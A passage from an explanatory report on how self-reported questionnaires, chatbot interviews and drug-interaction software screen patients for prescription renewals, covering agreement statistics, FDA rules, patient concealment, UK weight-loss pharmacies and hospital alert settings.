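*Feasibility of a self-completed history questionnaire* (2008), a London study, comes closest to the situation of a prescription renewal, because the women were already using hormonal contraception and wanted more. It compared 328 clients' answers with those their clinicians recorded during the consultation, and found agreement above 93% on every risk factor identified.

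These results are encouraging about routine questions, but they don't show how many ineligible people would get through. The women in Seattle were mostly young (90% were 30 or under), and more than three quarters had used a hormonal method for over a year. Few people in a group like that are likely to have a serious contraindication, so a questionnaire that recorded "no" for everyone could still match the clinician's assessments nearly all the time.

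Clinicians also learn much of a patient's history by asking the patient. If a woman doesn't know about a condition and her clinician doesn't test for it, both will write "no" and the study will count an agreement, as it would for Joan and a doctor without her laboratory results. The El Paso nurse could find the hidden cases because she measured blood pressure.

In Seattle, women reported severe headaches far more often than their providers did (12.4% against 3.3%), which fits the confusion over migraine in El Paso. They also reported possible pregnancy more often (7.3% against 3.5%). But only 2.6% reported smoking more than 15 cigarettes a day, while providers recorded 9.2%. So patients tended to be more cautious than providers, except about heavy smoking. The data can't show whether those women miscounted or preferred not to say, and people with a reason to distort their answers are a separate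 problem.

### How 87% agreement can hide a weak gate

Overall agreement is an average over eligible and ineligible people, and the eligible usually far outnumber the ineligible. A study from Nepal published enough of its data to show what this does. *Determination of medical abortion eligibility by women and community health volunteers* gave women a toolkit for deciding whether they could have an abortion with medicines. It included a checklist of medical contraindications and a dating wheel for working out how far along the pregnancy was, since the medicines are suitable only up to a certain point. Trained abortion providers then made their own assessments. These are the results for the dating wheel:

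| | Provider: eligible | Provider: ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman: eligible | 2,378 | 182 | 2,560 |
| Woman: ineligible | 234 | 297 | 531 |
| Total | 2,612 | 479 | 3,091 |

The woman and the provider agreed in 2,675 of 3,091 cases (2,378 + 297), or 87%. Because 2,612 of the women were eligible, a gate that admitted everyone without asking anything would have agreed with the providers 85% of the time. By this measure, using the wheel improved agreement by only two percentage points.

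Of the 479 women whom providers judged ineligible, 297 correctly ruled themselves out, so *s* is 62%. The other 182 would have gone ahead, which makes the leak share 182/2,560, or 7.1%. Among eligible women, 91% ruled themselves in, but 234 of the 531 women who ruled themselves out (44%) were eligible.

Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement that would arise by chance:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

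If the women's answers had been unrelated to the providers' assessments but had the same totals, the two would still have agreed about 73% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.865 − 0.727)/(1 − 0.727), or about 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. That is a fairer summary than 87%, but it still combines false admissions with false refusals, so someone designing a gate needs the four numbers in the table.

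Sensitivity can describe eligible people in one study and ineligible people in another, so the two figures aren't always comparable. In the Nepalese study, the test is for eligibility, so the specificity of 62% is the share of ineligible women who were stopped. Grossman and colleagues test for contraindications, so the equivalent figure is their sensitivity, 83.2%.

The Nepalese checklist did worse than the wheel, with 71% agreement, so the format alone doesn't make self-screening accurate. One plausible reason is that the wheel works out the answer from a date, while a list of illnesses requires the woman to know and interpret her medical history.

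### A statin from a website

Companies have tried several times to sell statins, which lower cholesterol, without a prescription in the United States. Regulators refused because too many consumers chose the drug when it was unnecessary or unsafe for them. The TACTiC trial, a recent test of the statin rosuvastatin led by the cardiologist Steven Nissen, moved this decision from the consumer to a web application.

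According to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024), 1,196 people entered their demographic details, cholesterol values, blood pressure and current medicines. The software showed each person one of three messages: "Do Not Use", "Ask a Doctor" or "OK to Use". People who got "Ask a Doctor" or "OK to Use" could continue to a video appointment, where a clinician reviewed their results, and then to six months of low-dose treatment.

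The software's answer matched the clinician's assessment for 90.7% of participants. By the end of treatment, outcomes matched for 98.1%. "Bad" cholesterol fell by 35.5% on average, which suggests that participants took the tablets. Serious adverse events occurred in 27 people, including one sudden death, and the investigators attributed none of them to the study. HBW Insight's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem* reports that a smaller, earlier study found agreement above 95%.

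This is good evidence that ordinary people can use a fairly demanding screening tool. The software applied the treatment guidelines, so nobody had to work out their own risk of heart disease. Applicants also had to enter their cholesterol and blood pressure values, which meant obtaining measurements that a yes-or-no form would not have required. Doctronic's protocol, by contrast, only requires patients to say whether they have had the appropriate tests.

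The 90.7% still leaves roughly 110 people about whom the software and the clinician disagreed and, like the 87% in Nepal, doesn't show how many the software wrongly admitted. An "OK to Use" for someone taking an interacting medicine could be dangerous, which is far more serious than the minor nuisance of an "Ask a Doctor" for someone who could have started at once.

The participants may also have been easier to screen than the general public. Only 4.1% had limited literacy, and all participants had internet access. Nissen acknowledged that needing internet access could be a barrier in some communities. AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin, paid for the trial, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024).

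### Medicines missing from the list

The statin software also needed a list of each person's other medicines, as does any eligibility check that screens for drug interactions. If a patient leaves out a medicine they take, the software may miss an interaction and wrongly admit them. If they list one they have stopped taking, it may warn of an interaction that no longer exists and needlessly refuse them.

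Nonprescription products are especially easy to leave out because people don't always think of them as medicines. Suppose Joan takes ibuprofen from the supermarket for her knee. Ibuprofen can strain the kidneys when combined with lisinopril, so a doctor would want to know. But if the service asks what "medications" she takes, she may well answer in good faith and name only what her doctor prescribed.

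The El Paso results suggest that it would help somewhat to ask patients about each category separately: painkillers, indigestion remedies, vitamins, herbal products, and anything borrowed from a relative. Patients would then only have to recognize what they take, rather than recall it unprompted. This can't help much if the patient doesn't know what is in a product, such as a cold remedy that contains a painkiller.

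Doctors' notes are not a perfect standard either. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* cites a series of studies that found persistent differences between what patients reported and what physicians wrote down. Lack of time and selective note-taking explain some of the differences. The paper also cites evidence that computerised histories are more complete and consistent than those physicians record alone. When a medicine appears in only one of the two accounts, either the patient or the physician may have left it out, but a study that treats the chart as correct will count both kinds of omission as patient error.

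### When the questioner is a chatbot

The studies so far have used fixed questions. A conversational AI can rephrase a question the patient didn't understand, follow up on a vague answer, and change course when something unexpected comes up. In principle, it could combine the checklist's coverage with a clinician's flexibility.

How developers set up a chatbot matters a good deal, and giving it a plan for what to cover can help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) assigned 802 US adults to different chatbots built on the same language model. Like the El Paso checklist, one type had such a plan. This guided agent gathered clinical background and helped the patient prepare questions for an appointment, while the control chatbot had minimal instructions. Clinicians who didn't know which system they were rating judged that the guided agent's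 conversations fitted the patient's health context in 98.9% of cases, compared with 90.4% for the control.

Patients also rated the guided agent higher, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians'. A company therefore can't treat user satisfaction as evidence that its interview gathered the right facts.

Without a plan for what to ask, a chatbot leaves users to decide what matters. In the interviews for *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 people worried that they would leave out key information when describing their symptoms to a general chatbot. One asked, "what if I miss something important and that shifts the entire response". The sample is small, but the worry is reasonable, because patients who don't know what information the system needs can't be sure they have provided it.

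The strongest test with real patients is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Google's AMIE system took a history by text from 100 adults with upcoming urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. It kept a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, used this to choose its questions, and summarised the history so that the patient could correct it. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds. When the researchers checked patients' charts eight weeks later, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

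Brodeur and colleagues excluded women known to be pregnant from their trial, because of an ethics-board restriction, and people with mental-health complaints, because earlier simulated studies had not validated AMIE for them. A research coordinator screened patients every day, after clinic staff had determined that the patients didn't need emergency care. Screening still missed two people, who were found to meet these exclusion criteria only once they were talking to AMIE.

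Two cases are too few to estimate how often out-of-scope users get past screening, but they show how a conversation can serve as a second check on eligibility. These users got past careful human screening at a leading academic hospital, where everyone was an established patient with a health record. An automated service open to the public will probably get more of them.

AMIE's patients, like those in Doctronic's urgent-care study, had a complaint to describe, so AMIE's success with them doesn't show that it would find Joan's kidney disease. None of these studies checked a chatbot's eligibility decisions against an independent examination, the way Grossman and colleagues checked a paper checklist in 2008, so the chatbot's false admission rate is still unknown.

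### The US rule for self-selection tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written requirements for software that decides whether a person may get a medicine without a prescription. Normally, a company can sell a drug this way only if consumers can use it properly with the label alone. If the label isn't enough, FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets the company add a step that consumers must complete first, such as an online questionnaire.

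The agency gives the example of a fictitious Drug X. Every buyer answers questions on a secure website, software calculates their risk of a serious side effect, and those with an acceptable score can buy the drug. The agency thinks some judgements that once needed a doctor's direct involvement may no longer need it, because technology can do the evaluation.

A company that wants approval must:

- explain why the extra step is necessary and how it ensures that the right people choose the drug;
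- describe what the consumer has to do and which answers count as passing;
- provide data showing that the label alone is insufficient;
- provide data showing that consumers choose or use the drug appropriately with the extra step;
- describe how the step works in practice.

The company has to work on the label before the questionnaire. An FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA officials tout open door policy* said the company should begin with a complete label and improve it through repeated testing. The official complained of companies "cherry-picking the warnings and precautions you like and ignoring the rest".

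The rule also requires consumer studies to include a wide range of people, with few exclusions beyond those who can't read and understand English. The proportion with low literacy should match that of US adults. This makes the people tested more similar to the eventual users. However, the agency sets no general pass mark for accuracy and judges each drug on its own risks. It also doesn't set how often people must repeat the questionnaire, though it gives every three months as one example for a long-term medicine.

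Some commenters worried about drug interactions and wanted questionnaires to cover diet, vitamins, complementary medicines and other nonprescription drugs. The agency didn't add this list to the rule. It answered that companies must ensure consumers understand any relevant interactions, and that the label must carry the major warnings.

After approval, the company must report a failure of the extra step within 15 calendar days of having the basic facts. The circumstances a report must mention include a consumer who obtained the drug without completing the step and one who completed it but couldn't get the drug. They do not include a consumer who passes the questionnaire after giving a wrong answer in good faith. If the software worked as approved, the rule may not treat that case as a failure. Such false admissions would then be discovered mainly through reports of harmful effects.

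The rule doesn't govern Utah's pilots, because they still issue prescriptions, but it is a useful standard for them. To meet it, Doctronic would have had to test its interview on a broad sample of renewal patients and show that the right ones passed. Its main study before launch did neither, because it examined urgent-care diagnoses.

The FDA estimates that developing a nonprescription drug costs $47.3 million with an additional condition and $31.1 million without one. For some drugs, a cheaper way to reduce false admissions is to offer a medicine that fewer people need to avoid. Progestin-only pills have fewer contraindications than combined ones, and in July 2023 the FDA approved one, Opill, for sale without a prescription and with no condition beyond its label.

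The rule was due to take effect on 27 January 2025. The new administration's regulatory freeze delayed it to 21 March, and FDA's delay notice (2025) then postponed it to allow more time for review, with a new date of 27 May 2025 according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Delays Nonprescription Drug Rules to May 27*. FDA Law Blog's *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the agency asked the public which further diseases people could safely treat with nonprescription drugs without professional supervision. According to FDA's web page on the rule as of July 2026, the agency had not yet approved any drug with an additional condition.

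## Users with a reason to give the passing answer

The women who filled in the checklist in El Paso were not applying for the pill, so a wrong answer gained them nothing. People who use a renewal service want their tablets, so they have a reason to hide a condition if disclosing it can only lead to refusal. If Joan knows about her kidney disease, she may lose the renewal by answering honestly, while the risk of keeping quiet is uncertain and comes later.

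### A rule under which withholding never pays

Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and may alter their own data before applying. The Contestant's payoff is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so a Contestant who would be rejected makes any change that wins acceptance and reduces their payoff by less than 2. The paper's example is a school that considers the number of books in a child's home, because that number predicts success. Parents could respond by filling the attic with unread books. Changing an answer on a web form takes almost no money or effort, unlike buying books.

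Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, study a narrower case, in which people can leave facts out but can't invent them. Let x be everything true about an applicant, and x′ the same information with some items missing. The rule f gives 1 for "admit" and 0 for "refuse". Withholding never pays if, for every x and every x′ that an applicant could produce from it by leaving things out,

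**f(x) ≥ f(x′)**

In other words, a fuller answer must never do worse than an emptier one.

This condition is hard for a medical questionnaire to meet. Most eligible patients have no contraindication to report, so the gate has to admit people who report nothing. The condition then requires it to admit people who do report a contraindication, which defeats the purpose of asking. A gate that relies on patients to report their own contraindications therefore can't at once admit suitable people, refuse unsuitable ones and make honesty the best choice for everyone. Such a gate stops nobody who knows which answer passes and is willing to give it, so *s* is zero for these users.

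Falsely ticking "no" to a direct question is strictly a lie rather than an omission, but the effect is the same because the form looks just like a healthy person's.

The service can solve this by asking for something that only eligible people can supply, such as a recent normal blood test. If every eligible patient had one, the service could refuse all incomplete forms. Krishnaswamy and colleagues point out that withholding is difficult to deal with only because some people have innocent gaps in their data. Their example is a college that accepts scores from either of two admissions tests. An applicant who sends only a good score on the second test may never have taken the first, or may have failed it. With the numbers they chose, the most accurate rule rejects all such applicants, including the honest ones it would otherwise have accepted.

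### A two-question example

Suppose a renewal service asks for a kidney test result and a blood pressure reading. Applicants can leave either blank but can't forge them. These are invented figures for 1,000 applicants:

| What is true of the applicant | Applicants | Eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney test normal, blood pressure normal | 600 | 600 |
| Kidney test normal, blood pressure never measured | 100 | 100 |
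| Kidneys never tested, blood pressure normal | 200 | 180 |
| Kidney test abnormal, blood pressure normal | 100 | 0 |

A lenient rule admits anyone with at least one normal result and no abnormal results, while a strict rule admits only people with a normal kidney test.

| Rule and behaviour | Admitted | False admissions | False refusals | Leak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, everyone honest | 900 | 20 | 0 | 2.2% |
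| Lenient, all abnormal kidney tests withheld | 1,000 | 120 | 0 | 12% |
| Strict | 700 | 0 | 180 | 0% |

Under the lenient rule, the 100 people with an abnormal kidney test can leave out the result and pass as untested. The strict rule prevents this, but it also excludes 180 eligible patients who have never had the test. It therefore results in 180 wrong decisions, compared with 120 under the lenient rule even if everyone with an abnormal result hides it.

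The strict rule is worth having only if a false admission is sufficiently worse than a false refusal. If all 100 hide their result, the strict rule does less harm when a false admission is more than 1.5 times as bad (180/120). If only ten do, a false admission must be more than 6 times as bad (180/30). A designer therefore needs a rough estimate of how many people will hide their result.

### The price in accuracy

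Krishnaswamy and colleagues also used real data to measure how much accuracy is lost under rules that never reward leaving information out. They used four sets of credit applications, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, and deleted a fifth of the values at random to imitate values missing for innocent reasons. One of their methods adapts logistic regression, which adds up weighted items into a score. It codes every item as zero or more, allows no negative weights and counts a missing item as zero, so leaving something out can never raise the score. They compared it with an ordinary model that fills each gap with a typical value.

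| Data | Ordinary model, honest applicants | Ordinary model, strategic withholding | Honesty-proof model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The honesty-proof model lost 0.4 to 3 percentage points when all applicants were honest. When applicants withheld information that would hurt them, the ordinary model lost 9 to 28 points and did no better than guessing on two of the data sets.

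The trade-off isn't always this favorable. In a version with only four items per applicant, another of the methods designed to remove the incentive to hide information lost 5.5 points on the Polish data with no benefit. There, the ordinary model happened to fill gaps with values that counted against the applicant, so hiding information rarely helped. A refill service could do the same by treating a missing laboratory result as a reason for concern.

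The experiment uses loan applications and assumes that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Few patients are that calculating. Krishnaswamy and colleagues also concede that their methods may hurt people with more missing data. In medicine, those would often be people without a regular doctor, whom the refill pilots are partly meant to help.

### How often people conceal

The most alarming figures come from medical trials, where volunteers lose a payment if screening excludes them. Devine, Waters and colleagues surveyed 100 people who had taken part in at least two studies in the past year for *Concealment and fabrication by experienced research subjects* (2013). Three quarters had concealed health information to avoid exclusion. The most common things to hide were health problems (32%), prescribed medicines (28%) and recreational drugs (20%). A quarter had exaggerated symptoms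 to qualify, and 14% had pretended to have a condition.

The 75% figure is far too high an estimate for a single form, because these were experienced volunteers and the question covered their whole lives. Stanford Medicine describes a review of 90 papers in which between 3% and 25% of healthy participants used some form of deceit. The consequences can still be grave. *Stories like ours continue*, an interview study of former serial volunteers in South India, includes a man who hid headaches and mild high blood pressure left over from earlier trials. Another volunteer had used documents that understated his age, which came to light only after he died.

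Ordinary patients have less at stake when they talk to a doctor, but some still withhold information. In Levy and colleagues' two samples, 22.5% and 17.6% of people had avoided telling a clinician that they weren't taking a prescription as instructed, and 13.9% and 8.8% had avoided saying that they had taken someone else's prescription medicine. Both facts matter when renewing a prescription. People who rated their own health as worse were more likely to have withheld something, so concealment may be more common among the patients it is most important for a gate to stop.

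Neither group is quite like renewal patients. The trial volunteers had a similar motive, since an honest answer could exclude them, but they were self-selected and volunteered often. Levy and colleagues' respondents were more typical, but the published list of 13 reasons for staying silent doesn't include fear of losing a treatment. The closest reason, not wanting to make a difficult change that the clinician would recommend, accounted for about a third of nondisclosures. The rate in a refill service probably lies between the two groups' rates, which are far apart.

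### Whether a computer gets more honest answers

There is a good argument that patients would be more honest with software than with a doctor. Survey researchers have often found that people admit more drinking, drug use and other sensitive behaviour on a computer than to an interviewer. One likely reason is that people feel less shame when filling in a form. Levy and colleagues found that patients withheld information partly because they feared judgement, and respondents gave embarrassment as a reason for 61% of nondisclosures in the younger sample and 50% in the older one.

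But in a survey nothing depends on the answer. When the computer also grants the request, the user is spared embarrassment but still has a reason to lie. Lying may even be more tempting, because there is no person to deceive. So the survey findings probably apply to questions that are awkward but don't decide the outcome, such as whether the patient skips doses, if the service responds to a "yes" with advice. The trial volunteers are the better guide for a question that the user can see will end the application. This conclusion is inferred from users' motives, and a direct test would have to vary both who asks the question and what the user stands to lose by the answer.

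### Weight-loss injections in Britain

Online pharmacies in Britain have unintentionally run something close to this experiment. They have sold drugs such as Wegovy and Mounjaro after a questionnaire. These drugs are for people whose body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight for height, is high enough, but many people who don't qualify want them. A Guardian investigation, summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2023), found that some pharmacies appeared to be prescribing to people who lied about their BMI. One reporter truthfully gave a BMI of about 20, well inside the healthy range, and still got a prescription.

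Which?'s *What to know about accessing weight-loss jabs privately* quotes a doctor who had treated growing numbers of emergency patients with complications including pancreatitis and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Most were of normal weight. Some had lied to online pharmacies, but others had bought the drugs from beauticians and similar sources, so false answers on questionnaires explain only part of the harm.

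People with eating disorders are at particular risk because the illness itself gives them a reason to hide it. In *Eating disorder experts warn over weight-loss jabs*, Clun and Cobham (2025) reported one clinician's warning that patients with a low BMI or a history of anorexia could get the injections by lying about their weight.

The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, changed its guidance in February 2025. Its *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) now says prescribers should not base decisions about such medicines on a questionnaire alone. They must independently verify the person's weight, height or BMI by video consultation, in person, from clinical records or through another healthcare provider such as the person's GP. If they can't, they should direct the person to someone who can assess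 them properly.

A phone call doesn't count as verification. According to the GPhC's answers to common questions, a photograph or pre-recorded video doesn't count on its own either, because weight is hard to judge from a picture and the sender may have edited it. A picture may be acceptable for a later supply if the prescriber verified the starting weight by other means.

Journalists found that people could still get past online pharmacies' checks with false information. BBC's *Online pharmacies rapped for selling weight-loss jabs without full checks* reports that two large providers, Voy and MedExpress, accepted orders based on false data and out-of-date images. Both companies promised stronger checks. In STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs*, a reporter received Mounjaro two days after applying with an altered photograph. The regulator said it had already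 taken enforcement action against around 18 pharmacies.

These orders are an informal version of a method from health research, in which a trained "scripted patient" presents with a fixed story. The method is useful because the tester knows the truth in advance. A few orders by reporters looking for failures can't establish a failure rate, but a regulator could run the same test systematically, with some testers disclosing the disqualifying fact and others concealing it. If a service admits testers who disclose the fact, as happened to the Guardian's reporter, its rules are faulty or nobody is applying them. If only the testers who conceal it get through, the rules work, and the weakness is that the service relies on what users say about themselves.

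The GPhC's *Weight management medicines and services* (2026) reviewed 1,307 concerns about these medicines and services from 2024 and 2025. About 11% were about poor verification of BMI. Other reports described supplies to people who were pregnant, under 18 or had a history of eating disorders. One questionnaire displayed the list of contraindicated medicines, which made it easier for users to give passing answers. Some reports accused pharmacies, which also profit when an ineligible user passes, of using online forums to point out ways around eligibility checks. The GPhC analysed the concerns as first reported and did not review the findings of later investigations, so the figures don't measure how often these problems occurred.

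Verification also created new problems for honest customers. Pharmacies rejected weights that wheelchair users had recorded on a hoist scale, and some asked for photographs in underwear or tight clothes, wrongly attributing the request to the regulator. Verification also doesn't settle every question of eligibility. One advocate of face-to-face checks told LBC that a person may have an eating disorder without having lost weight yet.

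The British guidance covers much more than slimming drugs. For long-term conditions that need monitoring, the GPhC expects prescribers to verify the patient's medical history with a GP, another provider or the clinical records. That rule would probably apply to Joan's lisinopril. Under Doctronic's protocol in Utah, most of the same history comes from the patient alone.

### Kious's objection to Legion's pilot

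When Utah approved Legion Health's service, Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told Hart for *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs* that some patients may give the system whatever answers will get them their medicine sooner. He accepted that psychiatry has always relied on self-report and that patients mislead human clinicians too. But a clinician also notices how patients present themselves and what they leave unsaid, and a chatbot may make it easier for people to adjust their answers until they get the result they want.

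Legion's president, Arthur MacWaters, replied that the company's process "does not rely on a single self-reported answer to unlock treatment". MacWaters pointed to the limits on drugs and patients, the automated safety screens, the pharmacist's involvement and the option to escalate to a clinician.

The limit to 15 medicines addresses the problem because it doesn't depend on what patients say. The rest of the defence is weaker. A patient's wish to pass can affect all ten answers, so they are no more independent than one. Legion excludes anyone who has had a recent dose change or a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. A pharmacy history might reveal the dose change, but a patient could hide the hospital stay unless the company checks for it elsewhere.

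The state relies on audits. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the rate of agreement with the AI must be above 98%. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterward, with a threshold of 99%. These reviews have the same weakness as Doctronic's, because a physician who sees the same false answer as the AI will probably agree with its decision, and the case will count as a success.

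Kious also said that most psychiatrists will probably refill an established patient's prescription for free and without an appointment, unless the drug is risky or they are worried about the patient. If so, the patients with the most to gain from Legion's $19-a-month service may include those whose own psychiatrist would want to see them first. That would raise *p*, the ineligible share of applicants. But many Utahns have no psychiatrist within easy reach, and for them the service may just be convenient.

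### Making the honest answer cheaper

Companies could start by not revealing which answer passes. A form can list harmless medicines among the dangerous ones and ask which of them someone takes, without saying which lead to refusal. This keeps the benefit of a checklist but won't stop a determined applicant for long. Hardt and colleagues warn that secret rules leak, and that outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

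Limits on retries address Kious's worry about adjusted answers. The service can keep the first set of answers and refer any later change in a critical answer to a clinician. A flat ban on corrections would be unfair, since many people get a question wrong in good faith. The GPhC also wants systems to flag people who order through several accounts. These measures don't help when a refused patient goes to a different company, unless the companies share records.

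Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add random checks to the theory. In their model, a person has no reason to fake an item if

**p × Δ ≥ D**

Here p is the chance of detection, though elsewhere it is the share of ineligible applicants. Δ is how much worse it is to be caught than accepted, and D is what the person saves by faking instead of taking the best honest alternative. In their example, faking lowers the person's payoff by 0.2, the honest route lowers it by 0.6, and Δ is 2. D is therefore 0.4, and a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter faking. If the honest route lowered the payoff by only 0.3, D would fall to 0.1 and a 5% chance would be enough.

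For a refill service, the honest route is an appointment with a clinician. Making that appointment quick and free reduces the reward for lying without threatening users. Severe penalties are a poor fit for medicine because patients often give wrong answers innocently. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that checks that sometimes accuse honest people do the most good at the level just high enough to deter faking, and more harm than good beyond it. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with harsh penalties, whereas a planner who cares about everyone would choose frequent checks with mild penalties.

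Utah's pilots partly reduce the incentive to give the passing answer. The Utah Department of Commerce promises that Legion's patients who don't pass will be "quickly connected to a clinician", which helps if the visit is prompt and costs nothing extra. If a Doctronic patient had to pay the usual $39 for a video visit after an honest "yes", the company would in effect be charging them for answering honestly. Joan would have much less reason to hide her kidney disease if she read on the form that a "yes" usually means a free call and a blood test, and that she may well keep the same tablets.

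## Drug-interaction alerts

A patient who answers every question honestly may still be taking two medicines that are dangerous together. Doctors, pharmacies and automated services look for such pairs with a *drug-interaction checker*, software that compares a patient's medicines with a database of known interactions. According to its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), Doctronic uses First Data Bank, a commercial product, to screen for interactions, allergies and contraindications.

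### From a medicine list to a warning

Suppose a patient takes the anticoagulant apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and naproxen, a painkiller that Americans can buy without a prescription. Both make bleeding more likely, so a doctor would want to know about the combination. A drug-interaction checker can stop it only if five conditions are met.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
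| List | The service collects the patient's medicines | The naproxen isn't on the list |
| Coding | Software converts each name into a standard code | A misspelt or similar name gets another drug's code |
| Lookup | Software looks up each pair and retrieves a severity level | The database has no entry for the pair |
| Filter | Local settings determine which warnings appear | The settings hide warnings at that level |
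| Response | Someone acts on the warning or overrides it | The person dismisses a warning that mattered |

Coding drugs is hard because one drug can have many names. Shops sell naproxen as Aleve and as an ingredient in some cold remedies. If the software records one of these remedies by its brand and not its ingredients, the lookup won't find the naproxen.

A patient taking n medicines has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to look up, so five medicines make 10 pairs and ten make 45. A pairwise check can miss harms that arise only from three or more drugs together.

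Customers have the most control over the filter. Co, Strasberg and colleagues describe the settings of Medi-Span, another commercial database, in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026). A hospital can set the minimum severity and minimum strength of evidence for an alert. Some hospitals also reclassify particular interactions from severe to moderate.

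If a warning gets through, it interrupts the person prescribing or dispensing. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the warning usually describes the interaction and the possible harm, and often recommends monitoring, a different dose or stopping one of the drugs.

### Two tests of pharmacies

Between December 2008 and November 2009, researchers visited 64 pharmacies in Arizona and tested their software with a fictitious patient who took 18 medicines. They scored 19 pairs of those medicines, of which 13 had a clinically significant interaction and six had none. The software got every pair right at only 18 pharmacies (28%). False alarms were rare. At the median pharmacy the software caught 11 of the 13 interactions (85%), and at the worst it caught only three.

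At the median, a quarter of the drug pairs that the software passed were dangerous. Like the leak share, that figure depends on the proportion of pairs that interact, and it would be under 1% if only 5% did. But the misses are hard to excuse, because the interactions were well known and the patient's medicine list was complete. The fault must have been in the coding, the database or the filters.

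In 2016, the Chicago Tribune tested the whole process, including the pharmacist. A doctor wrote prescriptions for drugs that interact dangerously, and 15 reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in Illinois and three neighbouring states. The reporters used their real names and answered questions truthfully, according to Columbia Journalism Review. At 52% of the pharmacies, nobody warned them. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Chicago pharmacies often sell risky drug combinations without warning customers* gives failure rates of 72% for independent pharmacies and 63% for the CVS chain. Walgreens failed almost a third of the time, ProPublica reported.

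These pharmacies had both prescriptions, so a drug missing from their records can't explain the failures. Either the software raised no alert or the pharmacist didn't pass the warning on, and the test doesn't show which. The Arizona results suggest that people were responsible for many of the failures, since the typical pharmacy's software there caught most interactions, though that study covered different drug pairs and years. Ray Long, one of the Tribune's reporters, blamed "flag fatigue" in NPR Illinois' *Many Pharmacists Fail To Warn Of Toxic Drug Interactions* (2016). Pharmacy computers also flag insurance problems, among other things, and staff who fill dozens of prescriptions a day stop noticing the warnings.

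### What hospitals switch off

Hospitals in the United States can test their prescribing software with a tool from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit organisation that rates hospital safety. A hospital enters fictitious patients into its live system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders medicines that would seriously harm these patients and records whether the system flags each order. Most of the harmful orders come from real cases of injury or death. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies a hospital whose system raises too many alerts on these.

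Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed ten years of these tests at 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Scores on basic checks, which include drug interactions and allergies, rose from 69.8% to 85.6%. Scores on checks that also require facts about the patient, such as a diagnosis, age or laboratory result, reached only 46.1%. Hospitals choose whether to take part, so the true national average may have been lower.

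To find the source of the failures, Co and colleagues ran Medi-Span through a 2018 version of the test with every alert switched on, before any hospital had installed it. They then compared its scores with the averages of hospitals that used Medi-Span.

| Type of check | Medi-Span, all alerts on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug and drug | 100% | 78.0% |
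| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Drug and diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug and age | 100% | 22% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

In every category, individual hospitals' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The database contained all the interactions in the test, so the misses must have come largely from how the hospitals had set up the product. The brand of health-record software made almost no difference.

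Two of the five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span and has an interest in the finding that it works if switched on. The 100% score also doesn't account for how constantly a system with every alert on would interrupt doctors. Still, the finding fits Classen and colleagues' observation that hospitals with the same software could score very differently.

The row for diagnoses matters most to Joan. A database can hold a warning about a drug and kidney disease, but the warning will appear only if someone has recorded the patient's kidney disease. Co and colleagues describe this problem with drugs that harm a fetus. The database can issue the alert, but most hospitals struggle to keep an accurate record of who is pregnant.

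More hospitals now meet Leapfrog Group's standard for computerised prescribing, but a hospital can meet it with a system that misses up to 40% of the serious errors in the test. *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met the standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. According to Leapfrog's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital can meet that standard if doctors enter at least 85% of orders by computer and the system alerts them to at least 60% of the serious errors in the test. Setup also still varies a lot. Co and colleagues cite 2024 test results for a group of 16 hospitals that all used the same record system and drug database, where scores ranged from 26% to 89%.

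### Why clinicians dismiss most alerts

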